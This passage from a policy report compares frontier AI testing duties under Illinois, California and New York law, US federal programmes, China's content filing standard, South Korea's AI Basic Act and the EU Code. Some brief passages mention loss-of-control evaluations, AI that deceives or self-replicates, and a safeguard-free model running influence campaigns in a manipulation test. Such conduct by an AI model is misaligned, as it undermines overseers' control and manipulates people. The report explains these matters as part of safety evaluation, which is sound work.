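The audit report must describe any material departures from these requirements, explain the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. It must explain the audit's methods and what information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

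SB 315 requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It does not require accreditation. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. Auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking.

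None of this requires the auditor to test a model. SB 315 requires an audit of compliance, although CSIS lists it as a law that makes third-party evaluation compulsory. If a company's framework commits it to a weak biological test and the company runs the test as described, an auditor could find full compliance. Because of the ban on misleading statements, a careful auditor may read transcripts and question whether the results support what the company published, but the law does not specify how far to go.

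An Illinois auditor reviews a year of the company's past conduct, while an external evaluator under the EU's Code tests a particular model before release, so neither report could replace the other. One firm might be able to do both jobs if it met both sets of independence rules. The audit would be most useful to a foreign authority as evidence that the developer ran the tests it reported.

Employees may also reveal that a company skipped a promised test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

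### What the federal government tests

CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements with five large developers. According to CSIS, it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to assess a model's capabilities and their implications for national security before public release. SecureBio has a contract to develop biological tests for CAISI, which shows that CAISI's testing covers biological weapons.

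CAISI cannot stop a release, and its findings do not trigger new duties under any of the three state laws. But a developer may have to mention CAISI's work when it reports how outside evaluators were involved. If CAISI found that a model gave substantial help with a weapon, a company that kept calling the risk negligible could also be accused of misleading the public. A voluntary federal test could therefore have legal consequences under state law, as a British finding could under the EU's Code.

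The White House became more interested in testing after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". President Trump pulled an early version of the order amid concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

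The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is voluntary for developers. It requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, administers the benchmarks.

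Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a process in which a developer works with the government to find out whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, some of whom the two sides choose together. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead places the 30 days before wider release. The difference affects launch schedules, because on Taft's reading a company that gives trusted partners early access would have to involve the government even earlier.

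Under the order, the result of a federal test determines whether a model qualifies for government access and a staged release. This makes the test a trigger evaluation, and the only one in the United States for which a government, not the developer, sets the capability threshold. But the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a company can decline to take part. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't rehearse it, as with the AI Office's private tests, and can't show its details to a foreign authority.

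The government also has compulsory powers outside this framework. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

### Whether a federal law will replace the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that preempted, or displaced, the three state frontier AI acts. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous AI laws". Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado, but that case concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination, not frontier testing.

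The administration can sue or withhold money, but an executive order doesn't repeal a state statute, so developers should treat the three laws as binding unless a court or Congress removes them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

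Two proposals in the House of Representatives show what a replacement might look like. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Tech Times also reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

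In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would create a single national rulebook covering public disclosure, independent audits, serious incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

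The case for preempting state laws is strongest when preemption comes with real federal duties. Companies sell one model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set national policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government has classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office lacks, and it can negotiate with foreign governments about accepting test results. Current state laws are similar, but they already differ in their deadlines for reporting incidents, filing schedules and audit rules, and dozens of states could add more.

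Opponents can reply that a freeze would remove the only binding American rules on frontier testing before anything equally strong replaced them. Three years is a long time for a freeze, given that a single model's release changed the White House's position within weeks. CSIS argues that states try out policies and that their experience should inform a federal law. The voluntary federal tests can't replace binding rules, because a developer with something to hide could refuse them.

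The patchwork argument is weaker than it sounds when applied to testing, because the three states use the same thresholds and list of dangers, and none prescribes a test. A company would therefore gain little from satisfying one law instead of three. The argument would become much stronger if states began to require different tests or incompatible audits. Each state law also lets developers meet at least some of its duties by following an equivalent federal rule, which would reduce duplication without preemption.

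Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but think the election could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and the president could veto any new bill. Both House proposals include independent audits, so a developer's preparation for the Illinois audit would probably still be useful even if Congress replaced the state laws.

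## What China and South Korea ask developers to test

In China, a company must test a public chatbot's answers against a list of 31 content risks before launch, and a national standard sets the pass marks. South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the American state laws because it requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks, reduce them and report the results. A developer that already tests for the EU or California has therefore done much of the work needed for South Korea but very little for the Chinese filing.

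### Which services must file in China

China's central government regulates public AI services through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This generally covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and models that customers reach through a programming interface. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's account based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, adds that officials may also include some products meant only for businesses.

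The duty to file applies regardless of computing power or revenue, but the Interim Measures exempt AI that isn't offered to the public in mainland China. A start-up with a small public chatbot therefore has to file, while a company that keeps a very powerful model for its own use does not. California, by contrast, exempts smaller companies from most of its testing duties but covers the largest developers' internal use of their models.

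Providers file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through its local offices. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications that directly use a filed model had registered separately with local regulators. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 more filings and 46 more registrations in January and February 2026. An application must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

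### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The details of the assessment first appeared in SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document, numbered TC260-003, from the national cybersecurity standards committee. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, builds on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company, so some of the companies that take the test also helped write it.

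Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- Violations of "socialist core values" (eight risks). These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Discrimination (nine risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age.
- Commercial violations (five risks), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
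- Violations of other people's rights (seven risks), including their privacy, reputation and health.
- Unsuitability for sensitive services (two risks). In fields such as medical information or critical infrastructure, the answers could be grossly inaccurate or fail to help the user.

To test for these risks, the provider builds three banks of questions, draws random samples from them and records how the model responds.

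| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum for each topic | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out risky content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
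| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each required subject | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

For the first bank, people grade one sample and software grades another, using keywords or a classification model. At least 90 percent of the answers in each sample must pass. The per-topic minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider decides how to distribute at least 870 more, so two companies can pass with quite different tests.

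The third bank prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and about gender and health. Some of these subjects are close to those in the refusal bank, so the model has to distinguish an ordinary question about Chinese politics from one that invites forbidden content.

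The 2025 standard calls for test questions in every language the service supports, not only Chinese, and for every kind of output, whether text, images, audio or video. Companies also have to update their question banks at least once a month and repeat the assessment after important changes to the model.

The assessment also covers the training data. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must be free of the listed risks. It also checks at least a tenth of all the data with software, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. A foreign developer that had not kept the required records of where its data came from might struggle to produce them later, and a report on the finished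 model's capabilities wouldn't replace them.

The 2025 standard puts the 90 percent pass mark in its main requirements, but the question-bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods. The refusal rates were requirements in TC260-003. An introductory note to the English translation of the standard questions how enforceable its stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. A provider would still be unwise to ignore the appendix, since the standard exists partly to support filing, testing and evaluation.

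### Who checks the answers

Under SAC/TC260's 2024 document, a provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The report states whether the service conforms to each provision and includes supporting evidence. If the provider ran the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal aspects must sign the report. One person can sign in two of these roles.

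According to Bit Wise, the company submits its test questions, blocked-keyword list and data-labelling rules along with this report, and opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC. Officials then question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not establish which ones.

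The official questions are not public. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that many concern politics and President Xi Jinping. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error. A developer that passes its own test with a score of 95 percent may still have to wait for approval.

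Experts disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang noted that lawyers saw many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators in effect ran a licensing system, because they didn't accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since the regulator gets access before launch and can keep a service offline. But the lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing, and the head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to make it cheaper for companies. In 2025, 446 services completed the filing, more than twice the 190 that had done so by August 2024. The process can evidently handle many more services than before, though the figures don't show whether officials test each one as thoroughly.

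### Why a pass says little about dangerous capabilities

The filing test measures a service's outputs, while a test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could help someone do, or do by itself. If a tester asks for help with a chemical weapon and the model refuses, the refusal counts as a safe response in the Chinese test. In a capability test under the EU's Code of Practice, the same refusal is almost no evidence of whether the model could help, so the testers would have to try harder to draw out an answer.

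The Chinese standard applies to the model's original output, before any outside filter changes it. But the model still has its refusal training during the test, and the standard does not require the tester to fine-tune the model, give it tools or set it a long task. It also has no equivalent of the Code's rule that testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model.

The scoring is also unsuited to rare but very serious harms, where one answer could contribute to a catastrophe. A model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 questions and still pass, and an insult about someone's occupation counts as much as useful advice on making a weapon. A model could therefore pass even if a few answers gave a criminal real help. An average works reasonably well for everyday content moderation, where the aim is to keep bad answers infrequent.

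The list of 31 risks doesn't specifically mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although some content about them would fall under the promotion of terrorism or other illegal material. One sentence in TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons, but the document set no test for any of this. The main chapters of the 2025 standard omit this sentence, so on this point the new version is further from foreign frontier testing than the old one.

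The refusal rates in a Chinese filing report could still give a foreign authority some evidence about how a model's safeguards perform under ordinary questioning, at least in the languages tested. But the authority couldn't use them to judge whether those safeguards would survive a determined attack, or how dangerous the model would be without them.

### China's work on frontier risks

Chinese institutions study the dangers that concern the AI Office and UK AISI. China introduced a national AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and expanded it in version 2.0 in September 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes how the framework addresses loss of control, including autonomous behaviour that could rival human control. The framework offers principles but sets no test that developers must pass. The government is now turning the principles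 into rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is the closest Chinese counterpart to a Western developer's safety framework. It covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A developer could compare these lines with its own capability thresholds, and a foreign institute would understand the tests behind them. But the framework is voluntary, and a company can complete the CAC filing without it.

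The World Internet Conference's more recent *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. Their involvement shows that people at major Chinese companies know about such tests, but it doesn't commit the companies to running any. The report does not represent the position of any institution or country.

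Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the Chinese authorities had also begun work on a safety benchmark for AI models. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These are mostly reliability and security problems, so the benchmark may not bring Chinese practice much closer to foreign tests for weapons or loss of control.

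It is hard to tell how much frontier testing Chinese developers already do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the firm could match to a specific model, and just nine of those results were available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The companies may have tested in private, and those that filed with the CAC gave it results that the public never saw, but foreign authorities can't rely on tests they don't know about.

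China still has no comprehensive national law on AI, but a future one could add testing duties. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on such a law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency had already pledged in July to accelerate the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Standards for the whole life cycle could include tests of dangerous capabilities during development, which the filing system doesn't cover. Wang's announcement contained no thresholds or tests, so developers can't plan for them yet.

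### Foreign test results in China

The Interim Measures and the requirements in the two standards do not mention foreign test results, but three provisions affect developers that want to use them.

TC260-003 lets a provider entrust the assessment to a third-party agency and doesn't specify the agency's nationality. A foreign laboratory might therefore be able to run the Chinese test if the regulator agreed. The laboratory would have to cover the 31 risks, so its existing report on cyber or biological capabilities would not be enough.

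Under the document, a provider that uses a different safety measure to achieve the same effect must also explain it in detail and prove that it works. This resembles recognition of equivalence but is much weaker, because the report still records that the service "does not conform" to the provision. The regulator must then evaluate the explanation.

Finally, SAC/TC260 requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to choose one that has been filed with the authorities. A Chinese start-up could not satisfy this rule by showing that an American model had done well in British tests. The main chapters of the 2025 standard omit the rule, but it may still apply, so a company should check with the regulator.

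The content rules also apply to developers that serve Chinese users from abroad. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if such a service breaks Chinese requirements, the CAC notifies other agencies to take technical or other measures against it. A favourable foreign evaluation is not a defence. China's talks with other governments about AI safety have not changed these provisions.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

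South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties into three groups: transparency rules for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for developers of frontier models, and wider governance rules for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the safety duties in Article 32 apply to "high-performance" AI, while Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact systems. One system can fall under several groups, so a very large model used in a sensitive field could have to meet both the safety duties and the rules for high-impact systems.

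An enforcement decree and a safety notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT supply the details. The draft notice generally sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The three American state laws use the same threshold, but the added criteria mean that a developer can't be sure from its computing records alone whether a model is covered. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, notes that companies can classify their systems themselves or go through a government agency.

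The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* gives a consultation period of 12 November to 22 December 2025. Two days after the consultation closed, the ministry said it would adopt the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

South Korea requires the developer of a covered model to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare to handle incidents, and submit the results to the government. The American state laws require published summaries for new models. The Korean submission is also very different from the Chinese filing, in which a provider counts acceptable answers.

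### Fines and the grace period

For at least a year, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines under the Act, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, the US agency that advises exporters. The Act's duties already apply, however, because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

The ministry has guaranteed only a one-year grace period, which ends in January 2027 at the earliest. The critical IAPP article *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes a grace period of several years and quotes official documents that call its effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A developer would be taking a risk by assuming so long a delay.

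Even after the grace period, the fines will be small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It lists fines for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying corrective orders or refusing inspections. It lists none for a poor risk assessment, so the ministry would probably have to order the developer to improve the assessment before it could impose a fine. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which is a much stronger incentive for a large company because a day offline could cost it far more than $21,000.

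### What foreign developers must do in South Korea

The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. A foreign developer without a Korean office must name a domestic representative if it meets any of several criteria. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the criteria in the draft decree included total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million), or an average of one million Korean users a day over three months. A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring a suspension or corrective order.

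These figures determine who needs a representative, while the computing threshold and risk criteria determine whose models are subject to the safety duties. A company with a popular app built on a modest model could therefore need a representative without having any safety duties. The ministry's September 2025 plans made clear that OpenAI and Google would have to appoint one, as The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported. The representative is legally responsible for answering government inquiries and for safety reports, so it needs access to the people who ran the tests, who will often be abroad.

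### The Kanana evaluation

The Act also gives a legal basis to South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which will oversee assessments of safety and trustworthiness, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Besides taking part in the Network's joint exercises, South Korea had begun to build its own testing capacity before the Act took effect.

On 29 December 2025 the ministry published the country's first safety evaluation of a locally developed model, Kanana Essence 1.5, from the internet company Kakao. The testers used South Korea's own tools. The model scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

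Both foreign models came out in 2024, so Kanana's better score is weak evidence of how it compares with the leading models of its own time. A ranking on safety benchmarks also doesn't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. The Act was not yet in force, so no legal duty depended on the outcome. The ministry presented the exercise as a way to develop expertise and contribute to international testing. It is more useful as evidence that South Korea can run such tests than as an assessment of Kakao's model.

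### Foreign test results in South Korea

South Korea does not appear to have a rule that accepts or refuses foreign test results under the Act. A developer can reasonably expect to reuse evidence from its own tests abroad, because the Korean duty concerns the model's risks, wherever the developer measured them. For example, a test of biological capabilities run in California may well help identify and assess a risk for the Korean submission. Reusing evidence this way is different from recognition, because the ministry would still judge the evidence and could ask for more.

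According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry has published a guideline on the safety of advanced AI and runs a help desk for companies through the Korea Software Industry Association. During the grace period, a foreign developer could ask the help desk whether the ministry will accept an assessment written for another government and what would have to be added.

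## Planning one set of tests for several regimes

A developer that plans its tests one country at a time may test for the same danger three or four times. It can avoid most of this repetition by finding out which regimes apply to its model, listing what each requires, merging the tests that overlap and scheduling the rest.

Two invented models, Alder and Birch, show how this works. Alder has 400 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Birch has 1 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens.

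### Which regimes apply

A developer can estimate the computing power of a training run with a simple formula:

Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For every token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the text, a multiplication and an addition. It takes part in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For the two models, this gives:

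- Alder: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Birch: 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Alder is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the American state laws and South Korea's draft notice. Birch is above both. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so its two weeks to notify the European Commission may also begin before then.

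The calculation is easy to get wrong. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If Alder had 2 trillion parameters in total and its developer used that number, the result would be 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the state laws covered the model. The state laws also count training after the main run, which the formula leaves out. Alder would cross their threshold after another 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of such training, slightly more than the main run used.

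| Regime | Alder | Birch | What else decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Full testing duties | Full testing duties | Whether the Commission accepts that the model is an exception |
| California, New York, Illinois | No duties | Framework and published results, or only basic facts and incident reports | Whether revenue was above $500 million in the previous year |
| South Korea | Probably no safety duties | Risk assessment for the ministry | Risk criteria in addition to computing power |
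| China | Filing and content test, if public | Filing and content test, if public | Whether the service is open to the public in mainland China |
| United Kingdom, US federal government | Tests by agreement | Tests by agreement | Whether the developer agrees |

Alder's position is probably the more common one. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026, and only three above 10²⁶. The number above 10²⁶ may be higher, because none of the three was Anthropic's even though Anthropic publishes a framework under California's law.

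A company with more revenue can have fewer duties under the state laws. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue makes Alder, and a start-up with $300 million makes Birch. The larger company has no duties, because Alder is below the computing threshold and revenue matters only if a developer has a model above it. The start-up must publish basic facts about Birch and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, the full duties begin in 2028. If it sells Birch in Europe, it will have most of the evidence it needs by then, because the EU requires the full tests whatever a company earns.

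In China, Alder's developer has to file if it opens a public chatbot, while Birch's developer doesn't if it stays out of the market.

### Sorting the tests

Once a developer knows which regimes apply, it can sort the tests by how much of the work they share.

| Group | Test | Who can use it | How to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run serves several regimes | Biological and chemical capability | EU, the three states, South Korea | Follow the EU's rules on elicitation |
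| | Cyber capability | Same | Same |
| | Loss of control | Same | Same |
| One test, run in different ways | Cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight | EU and the three states | Repeat cyber tasks without a human operator, and add theft and extortion |
| | Risks from internal use | Mainly the three states | Test before release and update the results, normally every three months |
| | Tests by outsiders | EU, UK AISI, CAISI | Use independent evaluators for the EU, and let the institutes choose their own tasks |
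| The test serves one regime | Harmful manipulation | EU | Develop a separate test |
| | The 31 content risks | China | Use Chinese question banks and pass marks |

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI can also learn from the results in the first group, although neither has to accept them.

A single test run can serve several regimes only if it meets the highest quality standard among them. For dangerous capabilities, that standard is Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets rules on skilled elicitation and access to model versions with few safeguards. If Birch's developer runs its biological tests to this standard, it can also use the results in its American and Korean risk assessments. It will probably have to start again for the EU if it begins with a quick multiple-choice test that satisfies only its own framework in California.

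The developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. The state laws' exclusion for information available elsewhere doesn't apply if the only other source is a foundation model, a broad category that includes many models weaker than frontier ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widely used. That comparison suits the state laws well. If a trial let the control group use today's chatbots, Birch might seem to add little, even if it gave help that nobody could get from a textbook or search engine.

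For cyber offence, one set of tasks can serve both the EU and the states, even though the states define it more narrowly. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, suggests a capability tier that would suit both. A model reaches the tier if, half the time, it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Birch's developer could run these challenges once for both the EU and the states, then add a smaller test with a human operator for the EU.

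The Chinese content test can almost never be merged with the EU's capability tests, because it uses the model with its refusal training in place, while the EU's tests need a version that refuses as little as possible. A developer can use the same staff and software for both, but not the same results.

### What developers do now

Leading developers already combine their compliance documents for California and the EU. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. It uses the EU's definition of loss of control, which is people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and adds California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. Anthropic also has one compliance framework for both. Each company keeps a separate voluntary policy that may go further than the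 law or use different definitions.

According to CSIS, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a great deal of alignment between the Code and several companies' published frameworks. But companies' tests are harder to align than their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, how often developers test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

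In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published tests with the Code's elicitation rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods, such as giving the model tools or several attempts at a task. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models it reviewed from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have used elicitation without reporting it, and all eight have had time to improve since.

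Even the three companies that described their methods used different ones. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its cyber tests. More attempts give a model more chances to succeed, so an authority couldn't fairly compare the two success rates, even though both methods might satisfy the Code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one set of tests can cover two products. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users can get from it. It notes which one it used for each test. The company ran most of the tests itself, but it also gave outside evaluators versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

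Tests for harmful manipulation, which only the EU requires, are the least mature. In Anthropic's test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran influence campaigns and scored within the range for the company's second manipulation tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models. METR's example framework leaves the manipulation tier blank for developers to fill in.

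OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its public framework contains no manipulation tiers, although the Code requires signatories to define them. The full version for the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI had already removed persuasion from its voluntary policy in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation that year, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* still included it in April 2026. A developer that follows Google's approach can use the same manipulation test for its own release decisions and for the EU.

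### The strictest version everywhere, or separate versions

A developer could run the strictest version of every test and use the results everywhere. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* that companies will adopt the EU's approach worldwide if it costs less than maintaining a separate system for each country. This works only if regulators elsewhere can interpret the results. Christoph also expects some countries with AI industries of their own to prefer domestic systems, even at a higher cost, to build their own testing capacity.

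For dangerous capabilities, the strictest version is usually the better choice. A weaker test for California might produce a lower score than the EU test of the same model, and the company would have to explain why it relied on the lower score. The stronger test also gives the company better information about its own product. Once the EU test has shown that Birch could help a novice make a weapon, the company can't reasonably ignore this when it launches the model in the United States.

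But no regime is strictest in every respect. The EU has the most demanding rules on elicitation, the American states have clearer rules on internal use, and China has fixed pass marks for content. A company that applied every rule everywhere would have to run the Chinese content test on models it never planned to offer in China. Its European launch might also have to wait for a provincial office of the Chinese internet regulator.

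Combining the regimes' rules in one document also creates a legal risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks a commitment in its framework (METR, 2026). If Birch's developer put a detailed manipulation test in a document that served both California and the EU, California might be able to penalise the company for skipping a test that California law doesn't require. The company can reduce this risk by stating which commitments apply to which regime. METR's example framework makes this easier by marking which clauses come from the Code and which from California's law.

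The best plan for Birch is therefore to run one core set of capability tests to the EU's standard, with separate additions for particular regimes. Alder's developer needs the same core for the EU. It could run weaker tests for its other markets, because Alder is below the American and Korean computing thresholds, but would gain little from this once it had the EU results.

### What testing costs

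Nobody appears to have published the measured cost of running a full set of trigger evaluations, or of repeating one for a second regime. The available figures are for single automated benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, costs thousands of dollars for some models. Another research team spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long texts.

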